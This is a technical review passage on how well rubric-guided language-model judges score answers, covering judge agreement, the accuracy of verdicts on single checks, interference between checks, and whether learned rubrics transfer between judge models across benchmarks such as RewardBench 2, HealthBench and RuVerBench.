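Splitting a criterion without adding anything to it may not help. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model divide the guidelines for judging news summaries into lists of sub-criteria, then gave both versions to five judges. Agreement among the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance-level agreement), fell slightly with the sub-criteria, from 0.577 to 0.556. On HealthBench, where they kept the wording of the criteria and changed only the presentation, it fell from 0.375 to 0.358.

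Agreement among judges is also an unreliable guide to accuracy. When Han and Kim rewrote the sub-criteria that the judges disputed most, the judges' agreement with each other on the summaries (alpha) rose to 0.069 above its level with the original guidelines, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

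## Can people see from the rubric why an answer got its score?

Even if headings add little accuracy, a rubric could still be worth using because it can help people see why one answer outscored another. It does this only if people can read the standard, the judge's verdict on each check is correct, and those verdicts produced the score.

A readable rubric doesn't guarantee that a judge applies it correctly or that its checks explain the score. In the earlier question about taking two medicines, anyone can understand the check for whether the answer says they interact. A judge could still wrongly mark it as met because the answer mentions interactions in general. A judge could also choose an answer for its confident tone and then cite the safety checks as the reason. If the answer happened to meet all of those checks, the explanation would be false even though every verdict was correct.

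How much of a score a reader can trace depends on the aggregation rule. Under additive aggregation, a program computes the score from the verdicts, so the reader can see how the verdicts produced the score but may not know what led the judge to each verdict. Auto-Rubric's judge gives only a ranking and one overall explanation, with no verdicts on separate checks. The required output puts the ranking first, so unless the judge reasons beforehand, it ranks the answers before it explains the ranking.

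### What each Auto-Rubric dimension contributes

Xie and colleagues study the dimensions by running the judge with only one of them, or with one removed. For a dimension $r_j$ of the rubric $R$, and a set $D$ of test pairs, they calculate three statistics:

$$\text{non-tie rate} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{the judge, using only } r_j, \text{ picks a winner on pair } i\big]$$

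$$\text{precision} = P\big(\text{the winner is the preferred answer} \mid \text{the judge, using only } r_j, \text{ picks a winner}\big)$$

$$\text{accuracy lost on removal} = \text{Acc}(R) - \text{Acc}(R \setminus \{r_j\})$$

Acc is the share of pairs the judge gets right. Xie and colleagues call the non-tie rate "coverage", a word other papers use for different quantities.

| Dimension | Non-tie rate | Precision | Accuracy lost on removal (points) |
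|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 91.9% | 62.8% | 4.4 |
| Explicit requirements | 85.9% | 59.2% | 3.7 |
| Clarity | 97.9% | 65.1% | 7.1 |
| Completeness | 97.2% | 65.9% | 4.8 |
| Tone and setting | 71.9% | 68.2% | 3.7 |

Xie and colleagues don't identify the test pairs or give a chance level. The formulas compare two answers, so random guessing would be right half the time, and the precision figures are 9 to 18 points above that. If a tie counts as half a win, a judge using a single dimension gets 58 to 65% of pairs right. That is low compared with the main experiments, where every Qwen3 judge scored at least 73% on all four benchmarks without a rubric. The test pairs may be harder than those benchmarks, or a judge that has to consider one quality may ignore others it would normally weigh.

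Knowing that the judge found one answer clearer tells a reader little about which answer people preferred. This low precision isn't a defect in itself, because the clearer answer can easily be the worse one.

When comparing answers only on tone and setting, the judge picked a winner in 72% of pairs, although many prompts have no character or fictional world to preserve. Every answer has some tone, so the judge may have found real differences. But it may also have picked the answer it preferred overall and attributed the choice to tone and setting.

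Xie and colleagues take the losses from removing each dimension as proof that none is redundant. The losses show that the judge responds to the rubric's text, but they aren't shares of the rubric's benefit. They add up to 23.7 points, and the loss from removing clarity alone is larger than the whole rubric's gain for Qwen3-32B on RewardBench 2 or RM-Bench. Unless the test pairs explain the difference, a partial rubric may be worse than none, because the judge treats the qualities it omits as unimportant. The survey by Chen and colleagues calls this risk criteria gap bias.

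General dimensions also make scores depend heavily on the judge's own knowledge, especially on code. One check in the rubric that Auto-Rubric learned from GPT-4's labels is for invalid calls to software libraries, but it can't list the valid ones. A reader can see that validity counted, but not whether the judge was right about a particular function. On RM-Bench's coding questions, the rubric learned from human labels raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy only from 74.9% to 77.0%.

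### Physicians' criteria in HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, sets a far more specific standard. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians wrote about 48,500 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Each criterion assesses one of five qualities of the answer, called axes: accuracy, completeness, communication quality, context awareness or instruction following. Each conversation also belongs to one of seven themes that describe the situation, such as emergency referrals or responding under uncertainty.

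The axes work like dimensions when developers report results. A developer can see that a model loses most of its points on completeness, or that it does so only in emergencies. The axes don't change the total score, which is calculated by adding up points across the criteria.

Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 consensus criteria recur across many. HealthBench uses a consensus criterion only where several physicians agreed that it was relevant. Physicians then marked whether particular answers met these criteria, so OpenAI could test its automatic grader, GPT-4.1, against their judgements. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) uses 29,511 of these judgements, each based on labels from two to five physicians.

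OpenAI measured agreement by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, while random marking would score at most about 0.5. On five of the seven themes, GPT-4.1 matched the physicians' labels better than the average physician did. The grader is therefore about as reliable as another physician, but physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion that they all consider relevant. The comparison also covers only the 34 recurring criteria, and not more specific ones, such as whether the answer mentions massaging the uterus after heavy bleeding, which may be easier to mark than a broad criterion about context.

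### How often is a verdict correct?

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably language models judge single checks. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 items, each with a model's output, one check and a human label for whether the output meets it. In 1,615 items the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other 843 it is a complete record of a coding agent's work, averaging 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4%, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

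The researchers report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met checks the judge marks as met and the share of unmet checks it marks as unmet. They calculate it for each category of check and then average the categories. Balanced accuracy matters here because 83% of the coding checks are met, so a judge that marked every check as met would have 83% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy.

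| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.2% | 81.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Human annotators, average | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges come close to the human annotators, though the comparison favours the humans because the final labels came from their own work. The judges date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

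If errors are independent, a judge with 94.7% accuracy would apply a 20-check rubric without error to only about a third of answers. RuVerBench's checks are also clearer than usual, because Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous checks and those that combine several independent conditions, as the first check in Xie and colleagues' rubric does.

Peng and colleagues read the judges' mistakes and found two main patterns. Judges often accepted partial evidence as meeting the whole requirement. One check required a coding agent to read a file before editing it. The agent didn't read a file it had just created before editing it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the check as met, as though the agent already knew the contents. Judges also added requirements. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described GitHub's filters for code matching public sources, because the report didn't explicitly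 call the filter a necessary safeguard.

Another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, replaced the rubric's standard with a sensible one of its own. The check required the agent's visible output to be in Chinese, but the judge passed English output because it matched the language of the user's prompt.

In research reports, judges assessed format more reliably than reasoning and facts. In coding records, they were least reliable on tool use and project rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 86.0% when judging whether the agent had done the task, but 72.1% when judging whether it had used its tools correctly. An overall accuracy figure can therefore hide which checks are least reliable, and errors on those checks matter more when a policy trains on them.

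The errors depend on the judge. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 shared only 16% of their errors on reports and 21% on coding records. A second judge could catch many of the first judge's errors, but running the same judge again can't correct a mistake it makes consistently. In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of nine runs on 20% of the coding checks.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on research reports from three systems, using 931 checks written by experts. The judges agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. Two different verdicts on one check can't both be right, so the judges' average error rate must have been at least about 11%. They disagreed on 28% of checks that call for critical analysis, about twice the rate for checks on depth or on listing items. With the same rubrics, the reports from OpenAI's system averaged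 0.62 under one judge and 0.77 under the other, a difference nobody could have predicted by reading the rubrics.

Part of the standard is also in the judge's instructions, so a reader needs to see them as well as the rubric. Peng and colleagues kept the checks fixed and told judges to pass an output only if it met the check explicitly and completely. On coding records, this instruction raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. These figures come from a fifth of the benchmark. That subset probably includes only about 30 unmet coding checks, so a few verdicts could account for much of each change.

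### When one check affects another

A teacher who likes an essay may raise its scores on every quality, a tendency known in educational measurement as the halo effect. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for this effect in 12 language models that scored 2,377 student essays. Sunkavalli measured how strongly a judge's scores for different qualities still moved together after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's quality and the judge's severity.

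When a judge scored several qualities in a single call, a common impression influenced all the scores. Asking about each quality in a separate call halved this halo effect. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained human markers, but the result reversed when people and models scored the same essays on the same scales. That left no credible evidence that the models were worse. Even so, a high score for organisation may partly reflect a good impression of the argument.

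Other checks in the same rubric can also change a verdict. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, a 2026 study from Peking University and Tencent, states the ideal as an equation. For one answer and a check $r$ that appears in two rubrics, $R$ and $R'$, a judge should give

$$\text{verdict}(r \mid R) = \text{verdict}(r \mid R').$$

The researchers tested this by judging each HealthBench criterion alone and then with up to nine others from the same rubric.

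| Judge | Verdicts that stayed the same | Answers on which every verdict stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% |

Random variation can't explain this, because repeated runs under the same conditions agreed at least 98% of the time. Reordering the checks reversed some verdicts. The effect also occurs with short rubrics. On a test with only three scales per answer, Qwen3-32B kept all three scores unchanged on just 41% of answers.

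The researchers then trained judges to give the same verdicts on a full rubric as they give on single checks. The share of unchanged HealthBench verdicts rose from 81.9% to 87.4% for Qwen3-8B but didn't improve for Qwen3-32B. The training target was the judge's own verdict on the single check, so a higher share means the judge is more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Showing judges a check alone isn't always better, since seeing the dimensions above a check helped them in Qian and colleagues' experiment.

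These results are compatible with *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, where marking the whole rubric in one call made no clear difference to accuracy on short chemistry answers. If a tenth of verdicts change, and as many become right as become wrong, accuracy stays the same. But a student who asks about one particular mark would still get an answer that depends on which other checks were in the prompt.

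Judging checks together reduces accuracy on long material. When Peng and colleagues put two checks into one call, Kimi K2.6's balanced accuracy on coding records fell by 20 points. With five checks, GLM-5.1's fell by 35 points. On research reports, the changes ranged from a loss of 6.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The coding results again come from the small subset, but every judge lost accuracy with four or more checks per call, probably because the judge has to find separate evidence for each check in a record that can run to 180 turns.

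### Did the checks decide the score?

Good evidence shows that a rubric as a whole influences the judge. Human rubrics made judges far more accurate on RubricBench, and principles learned from reversed labels changed GPT-4o's choices. Neither result shows that a particular check decided a particular verdict.

People can't rely on the judge's explanation to show why an answer got its score, because even a reason given for a single check may be a rationalisation, as Rao and Callison-Burch warn. In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose RULERS, a method that keeps a stricter record. It turns a rubric into a fixed checklist and has the judge mark each item as absent, partly present or clearly present. The judge must cite evidence from the text, and a program checks the citation where it can.

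This catches invented quotations and shows a reader where to look. It doesn't prove that the quotation supports the verdict, or that the judge relied on it. RULERS also makes the final score harder to follow, because a reader can no longer get it by adding up the checklist. A regression fitted to 200 human-scored examples combines the scores for different qualities, including their squares and products, and a further step matches the results to the distribution of human scores. On one set of student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with human scores rose from 0.44 to 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Hong and colleagues' controls suggest that the calibration doesn't account for all of this gain.

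A judge might also reach a verdict without using the answer. Some checks are met by almost every answer and others by very few, so a check's wording alone may suggest the likely verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) looks for such signals in the rubric text, independently of the answer. Most of RuVerBench's coding checks are met, so a judge could be right on most of them by marking every check as met.

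Sunkavalli found some indirect evidence by paraphrasing a rubric's scoring instructions and checking whether the order of the judges, from strictest to most lenient, changed. It barely changed for essays in Portuguese (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for essays in English (0.56). Judges evidently respond to wording as well as meaning, so a developer who edits a check can't easily tell whether a new score reflects the new requirement or just the new phrasing.

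Xie and colleagues' removals come closer to a causal test, but they delete whole dimensions and report only the net change in accuracy. If removing a dimension makes 12 right choices wrong and 8 wrong choices right, the reported loss is only four choices, although 20 changed. A more direct test would edit one check and keep the answer, the other checks and the judge's instructions fixed. If the check requiring Chinese output were changed to require English, a judge that follows the rubric should reverse its verdict on that check and keep its other verdicts the same. Paraphrasing checks without changing their meaning would show how many verdicts change because of wording alone.

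## Does a rubric made with one judge work with another?

Xie and colleagues describe a learned rubric as portable across judges. Developers may need this portability when a judge model goes out of date, or when they train a policy with a small, cheap judge and evaluate it with a large one. If a rubric works only with the judge used to make it, developers have to build a new rubric whenever they change judges, and a policy's gains under one judge can disappear under a stronger one.

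### Accuracy, rankings and verdicts

A rubric can work for a new judge in one respect and fail in another. Its accuracy gain transfers if the new judge $J'$ picks the preferred answer more often with the rubric $R$ than without it:

$$\text{gain}(J', R) = \text{Acc}(J', R) - \text{Acc}(J', \varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no rubric. The ranking transfers if both judges put the answers in the same order. The verdicts transfer if both judges mark the same checks as met.

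Suppose a strict judge finds that answer X meets four of seven checks and answer Y meets three, while a lenient judge gives X six and Y five. Both rank X first, but they disagree on at least four of the fourteen verdicts. Two judges can also be equally accurate and still rank answers differently. If each is right on 80% of pairs, they might agree with each other on only 60%.

Sun and colleagues had one judge apply two different rubrics to RubricBench. The judge was right on 82.8% of pairs with one rubric and 83.1% with the other, but its choices differed on 307 of the 1,147 pairs. Most of the evidence on transfer covers only accuracy, which can hide such differences.

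### Auto-Rubric with other judges

Xie and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet write rubrics, then tried each model's rubrics with several judges on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They report that every rubric improved every judge's accuracy. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-32B's rubrics worked best across judges. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest as a judge, but its rubrics helped the other models less.

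Judging well and writing rubrics for other judges therefore seem to be different skills. A strong model might leave out details that it doesn't need but a weaker judge does, although Xie and colleagues didn't test this. Some of the difference between writers could also be chance, since a second rubric from the same writer would score slightly differently.

According to the text, GPT-4o gains 7.0 points on RewardBench 2 with Qwen3-32B's rubrics. In the full results, this matches only the rubric learned from GPT-4's labels, which raises GPT-4o from 72.00% to 79.00%. The rubric learned from human labels raises it to 78.56%, a gain of 6.56 points.

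The next table shows what the human-label rubric did for Qwen3-32B, which wrote it, and for five other judges.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, no rubric | RewardBench 2, rubric | RM-Bench, no rubric | RM-Bench, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 75.55% | 82.27% | 85.67% | 88.11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.30% | 81.66% | 87.70% | 83.15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.78% | 86.46% | 87.55% | 89.51% |
| GPT-4o | 72.00% | 78.56% | 72.80% | 76.83% |
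| Claude 4 Sonnet | 86.70% | 86.90% | 85.70% | 89.49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.80% | 45.36% | 55.99% | 58.57% |

On RewardBench 2, GPT-4o gains almost as much from the rubric as Qwen3-32B does, so a judge doesn't need to have written the rubric to benefit from it. Claude 4 Sonnet gains only 0.2 points on that benchmark (about four prompts) but 3.8 points on RM-Bench.

The rubrics lower scores in only two of 56 comparisons, which cover seven judges, four tests and both rubrics. With one rubric, Qwen3-14B loses 4.6 points on RM-Bench, even though it belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the rubric. It gains one point with the other rubric, which was learned from GPT-4's labels, but that rubric lowers GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench by 2.6 points.

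The human-label rubric raised all six judges' averages over the four tests by 1.6 to 4.0 points, while the older MT-Bench instruction changed them by between −4.0 and +0.7. This suggests that the gains didn't come from giving the judge just any sensible instruction. A prompt adapted from Arena-Hard was more competitive. It beat the learned rubric on RewardBench 2 for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, but its four-test average was lower than the rubric's for every judge.

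Llama-3.1-8B improves on all four tests with both rubrics, by 1.6 to 3.6 points, but stays far below Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size. Its best score on RewardBench 2 is 46.2%, 28 points below Qwen3-8B's score without a rubric. On RewardBench, Llama gains 3.6 points and Qwen3-8B, already at 93%, gains 0.6, which fits Xie and colleagues' suggestion that weaker judges benefit more. But on RewardBench 2, Llama gains only 1.6 points, while Qwen3-8B gains 6.5. A judge needs some ability before it can make much use of the rubric.

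For images, *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 77.5% with rubrics from the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, and to 79.2% with Gemini's own.

### Support Vector Rubrics: a shared bank of criteria

With Auto-Rubric, each new judge decides how much each criterion counts. Support Vector Rubrics (SVR), the method of Sun and colleagues, learns these weights in advance. It keeps one bank of criteria for all prompts, and a small trained network called the selector picks a few criteria for each prompt. The judge only compares the two answers on those criteria.

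The bank was built from preference pairs in HelpSteer3. For these pairs, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B generated criteria that the preferred answer met better than the rejected one. Removing near-duplicates and weak entries left 1,024 criteria, averaging 15 words each. One of them requires an answer to contain exactly the number of items the user asked for.

For each criterion, the judge marks both answers as passing or failing and names the better one. The difference between the pass marks contributes −1, 0 or 1, and the named preference adds or subtracts 0.25. With $z_i$ for this result on criterion $i$, the comparison between answers $y_a$ and $y_b$ is

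$$F(x, y_a, y_b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x, y_a, y_b).$$

The selector sets $\alpha_i(x)$ from the words in the prompt, and most of these values are exactly zero. The weight $w_i$ is the same for every prompt. A positive $F$ means $y_a$ wins.

Suppose three criteria have combined weights $\alpha_i w_i$ of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. If only $y_a$ passes the first criterion and only $y_b$ passes the other two, then $F = 0.75 - 0.25 - 0.125 = 0.375$ and $y_a$ wins, whereas $y_b$ would win if the weights were equal.

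Training fits the selector and the weights by minimising $\log(1+e^{-F})$, with the preferred answer as $y_a$. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $F$ in place of the difference between two scores. An extra term penalises the selector for choosing near-duplicates.

The procedure then collects the hard pairs, on which $F$ is at most 0.2. For each, a model writes a new answer that looks plausible but is worse than the preferred one. The procedure draws more criteria from these pairs and repeats the fitting, for three rounds in all. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose dividing line depends on the examples closest to it.

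Sun and colleagues then froze everything and replaced GPT-OSS-120B with four other judges on RubricBench.

| Judge | No rubric | SVR | Gain from SVR (points) | Its own rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (used in training) | 55.2% | 82.8% | 27.6 | 59.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3% | 77.4% | 22.1 | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1% | 80.3% | 24.2 | 51.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5% | 80.2% | 23.7 | 64.4% |
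| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7% | 82.4% | 18.7 | 57.6% |
| Average | 57.4% | 80.6% | 23.2 | 57.3% |

Excluding the training judge, the SVR average is 80.1%. The four new judges gain an average of 22 points over using no rubric, compared with 28 for the training judge, so most of the gain transfers. Qwen3.5-397B improves the least, by 19 points, and started from the highest baseline.

The bank is a flat list of criteria, and the trained selector and weights transfer with it, unchanged whichever judge is used. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected criteria equal weight, the training judge's accuracy fell from 82.8% to 64.3%. With only the top criterion for each prompt, it was still 81.5%. The weights apparently work mainly by letting one well-chosen criterion outweigh the others. This leaves the judge little to interpret, which may be why such different models reach similar accuracy.

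It is less clear how far the result extends beyond RubricBench. The worse answer in its pairs is often longer or more polished, so criteria that favour restraint may do unusually well there. On RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, the training judge averages 87.2% with SVR and 87.0% without a rubric. The other four judges were tested only on RubricBench.

The size of the gain also depends on how researchers prompt the judge when it has no rubric. Without one, GPT-4o-mini scored 56.1% in Sun and colleagues' tests and 40.2% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

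The gaps in the bank also carry over to a new judge. Only 33 of the 1,024 criteria concern safety, and on the safety section of RewardBench 2, SVR lowers the training judge's accuracy from 83.3% to 72.4%. The bank also has no criterion for whether the answer did the task at all. When a user asked for a polished version of a personal statement, SVR ranked a tidy list of suggestions above the rewritten text.

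### EvoLM: gains within a model family

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained Qwen3-8B to write a separate rubric for each prompt, with the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B as judge. The judge scored a better and a worse answer using the rubric, and the reward for the rubric writer was

$$0.7\,(s^+ - s^-) + 0.3 \cdot \text{valid format},$$

where $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two scores and the last term is 1 if the judge's software can read the rubric. The pairs came from the model's own outputs, such as a late answer and one from earlier in training, so nobody had to label them.

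The researchers then gave the trained writer's rubrics to three judges that were not used in training. They compared these rubrics with ones that the original Qwen3-8B wrote when prompted.

| Judge | RewardBench 2, prompted | RewardBench 2, trained | JudgeBench, prompted | JudgeBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (used in training) | 26.2% | 46.0% | 36.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.7% | 62.4% | 46.6% | 62.3% |
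| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 40.5% | 43.9% | 38.0% | 39.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.1% | 28.7% | 24.6% | 35.7% |

Qwen3-8B gains 22.7 points on RewardBench 2, more than the training judge. Judges from other model families do less well on this benchmark. OLMo gains 3.4 points, entirely from the Ties section, where it rises by 25 points. Its average over the other five sections falls by about one point. Mistral loses 1.4 points on RewardBench 2 but gains 11.1 on JudgeBench.

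Factors other than model family could also explain this result. The rubric writer started as Qwen3-8B, so the writer and that judge share nearly all their knowledge. Qwen3-8B may also be a more capable judge than the other two. Testing larger Qwen models and strong judges from other families would help separate these explanations.

The baseline for these figures is another rubric, so they don't show gains over a judge with no rubric. In Xie and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 74.4% on RewardBench 2 without a rubric, 12 points more than with EvoLM's trained rubrics. But that judge compared answers side by side and voted over ten runs, while EvoLM's judge scored each answer separately. Most of the JudgeBench figures in the table are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because ties counted as errors. The experiment shows that trained rubrics usually work better than prompted ones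 with a different judge, but not whether they work better than no rubric.

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to criteria becoming more concrete during training. The share that contain a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. For a geometry problem, the rubric put 80% of its weight on whether the answer gives a maximum area of 144. Almost any judge can check for that number, but if the rubric writer miscalculated it, every judge will reward the same mistake.

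The researchers also tried training the writer with five small judges at once. They report that all three versions of this method consistently beat single-judge training, but their figures don't support that for OLMo-3-7B. On RewardBench 2, two versions scored 38.3% and 39.5%, below both the single-judge writer (43.9%) and prompted rubrics (40.5%).

The version that did help OLMo raised its score to 45.1% there and 47.4% on JudgeBench. It had the simplest reward, which was the share of judges that scored the better answer higher, minus a penalty when the judges disagreed. One of the five training judges was a small, older OLMo model, so this result is weak evidence about judges from unfamiliar model families.

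### Do rankings and verdicts carry over?

There is less evidence about rankings. In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write rubrics and tested them on 700 questions that already had expert rubrics. Qwen3.5-27B scored eight models' answers to each question, once with the generated rubric and once with the expert one. With rubrics from the best rubric-writing model, it ordered 61% of answer pairs the same way as with the expert rubrics.

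Chen and colleagues report that their main conclusions, about which writer's rubrics come closest to the experts', hold with other judges. But a writer can stay in first place even if the judges rank many individual answers differently. To test whether rankings of answers transfer, researchers would have to give the same rubric to two judges and compare their rankings.

As for verdicts, the two strong judges that Rao and Callison-Burch compared agreed on only 78.5% of checks. Qian and colleagues tried to reduce such disagreement by choosing criteria on which judges agree. For 750 RubricBench prompts, they took a pool of revised criteria and had two judges, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, score six sample answers on each. They then preferred sets of criteria with a high value of

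$$U = D - V - 0.10\,R - 0.02\,(n-1).$$

$D$ is how much the scores vary among the answers, $V$ is how much they vary between the judges, $R$ is the share of criterion pairs with nearly identical score patterns, and $n$ is the number of criteria. The researchers measured the results on the two answers RubricBench supplies for each prompt, which were not used in the selection.

| How the criteria were chosen | Variance between judges | Invalid criteria | Accuracy |
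|---|---|---|---|
| Written directly | 0.275 | not measured | 48.1% |
| Written with instructions to be valid and stable | 0.273 | 0% | 48.4% |
| Selected by $U$ | 0.251 | 17.84% | 49.0% |
| Filtered for meaning, then selected by $U$ | 0.263 | 0% | 49.9% |

Asking the writer for criteria that judges would agree on had little effect. Selecting by $U$ reduced the variance between judges by 9%, but 17.84% of the selected criteria failed the test of meaning. A criterion such as "uses at least three headings" would separate many answers and get the same verdict from every judge, even if the user didn't care about headings. Filtering out invalid criteria first removed this problem but roughly halved the reduction in variance.

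The accuracy figures are averages over the two judges, and none is distinguishable from guessing. The best method gained the equivalent of 14 pairs out of 750. The same two judges helped select the criteria and applied them in the test, so the experiment shows that developers can tune criteria to two particular judges. A third judge might not agree with those two any more than before.

### Is the hierarchy responsible?

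Rubrics can transfer between judges without a hierarchy, as SVR's flat bank and EvoLM's short lists of three or four weighted criteria do. Auto-Rubric's hierarchical rubrics also transfer, but Xie and colleagues compared them with flat versions using only one judge, Qwen3-32B. That model also wrote the rubrics, so the comparison can't show how the headings affect a new judge.

Headings might help a rubric work with a second judge, because two models may read a terse check differently and a heading shows both what the check is for. In Qian and colleagues' experiment with deliberately broken checks, showing the dimensions above each check helped both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.1 405B, but didn't consistently narrow the gap in accuracy between them. The gap fell from 7.1 to 6.5 points for single violations and from 16.7 to 13.8 for violations in different dimensions, but rose from 2.5 to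 4.3 for several violations in one dimension. The researchers don't report how often the two judges gave the same verdict.

The most suggestive result comes from a smaller test of ARTS-Hybrid with two judges, apparently on JudgeBench.

| Rubric | Qwen3.5-397B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 57.4% |
| Flat, one pass | 80.6% | 41.5% |
| Flat, answers seen | 79.4% | 56.0% |
| Qworld | 80.0% | 63.9% |
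| ARTS-Hybrid | 85.7% | 69.7% |

Qworld and ARTS-Hybrid, the two methods that build a tree, improved both judges' results. The flat one-pass rubric raised Qwen3.5's result by 3 points and lowered Llama's by 16. However, ARTS-Hybrid's lead could come from its filtering and calibration just as plausibly as from its tree. It was also calibrated with a Qwen and a Llama model, the same families as the judges in this test.

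The Llama baselines are also doubtful. The figures for no rubric and for the two flat rubrics are identical to those Shen and colleagues published for JudgeBench. In that experiment, Llama wrote its own rubrics. If Qian and colleagues reused the figures, the rubrics compared in the Llama column have different writers as well as different structures.

Qian and colleagues' test with broken checks did vary the headings and the judge while keeping the checks the same. But experts wrote those checks, so neither judge had helped to make them. These experiments therefore don't show whether headings help a rubric move from its original judge to a new one. A researcher could test this by taking one set of checks in two versions, $R_{\text{tree}}$ with headings and $R_{\text{flat}}$ without, and giving both to the judge that helped make them, $J$, and to a new judge, $J'$. The quantity of interest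 is

$$T = \big[\text{Acc}(J', R_{\text{tree}}) - \text{Acc}(J', R_{\text{flat}})\big] - \big[\text{Acc}(J, R_{\text{tree}}) - \text{Acc}(J, R_{\text{flat}})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the headings with the new judge, and the second is their effect with the original judge. If both are positive and about equal, the headings help judging in general. If $T$ is clearly above zero, they help specifically with the change of judge. A third version with mismatched headings would control for the longer prompt, and several rubrics from each writer would show how much the result depends on a single draft. Recording every verdict would allow the same comparison for rankings and individual checks.

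The test would need thousands of pairs. If a judge reaches different results with the two versions on 10% of pairs, detecting a benefit of one percentage point for that judge at two standard errors takes about 4,000 pairs. Detecting a $T$ of one percentage point takes about 8,000 pairs, more than four times the number of prompts in RewardBench 2.

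## What can a rubric do while the model's weights stay fixed?

Rubric methods involve at least two models, the judge and the policy, and can train one while leaving the other fixed. Auto-Rubric learns its rubric without training any model, but Xie and colleagues then use the fixed judge's choices to train a policy. Paramasivam and Rajkumar train only the judge, RubriX, which turns an answer and each level of a rubric into embeddings and returns a probability for every level without writing any text. With both models fixed, a developer can still improve results by using more computation on each verdict or answer.

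### Asking the same judge several times

A judge's output is partly random, so its verdict on the same answers can vary. Majority voting runs the judge several times and takes the most common verdict. This corrects occasional errors, but makes the judge less accurate on pairs it usually gets wrong. If each run independently picks the better of two answers 70% of the time, a majority of five runs is right 84% of the time. On a harder pair, where each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

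On RewardBench 2, Xie and colleagues' rubric raised a judge's score by 6 to 7 points whether the judge used 1, 5, 10, 20 or 30 votes. With or without the rubric, the judge improved most between one vote and five, and gained little after that. This would make sense if the rubric changes which answer the judge usually prefers, since extra votes only make that preference more reliable. The researchers recommend five to ten votes, which multiply the computation needed for every judgement.

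The Ties section, where the lead was about 25 points, has 102 prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". That prompt has seven correct answers and any number of wrong ones. Malik and colleagues designed the section to test whether a reward model puts every correct answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one correct answer to another. Their score therefore also depends on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones.

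On these prompts, a good judge should avoid wrong answers and have no strong preference between equally good ones, such as "red" and "green". Xie and colleagues leave out the second requirement when they describe the prompts as ambiguous cases in which the rubric helps a judge decide. Their figures for Qwen3-32B, 56.86% and 82.35%, match 58 and 84 prompts out of 102, which suggests that they marked each prompt right or wrong instead of using Malik and colleagues' weighted score. If so, the gain shows that the judge got better at avoiding wrong answers, but not that it treats equally good answers as equal.

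### Drawing several answers and keeping the best

In best-of-N selection, a fixed policy writes N answers to a prompt, a judge scores each one with the rubric, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. Each prompt requires N answers and at least N calls to the judge.

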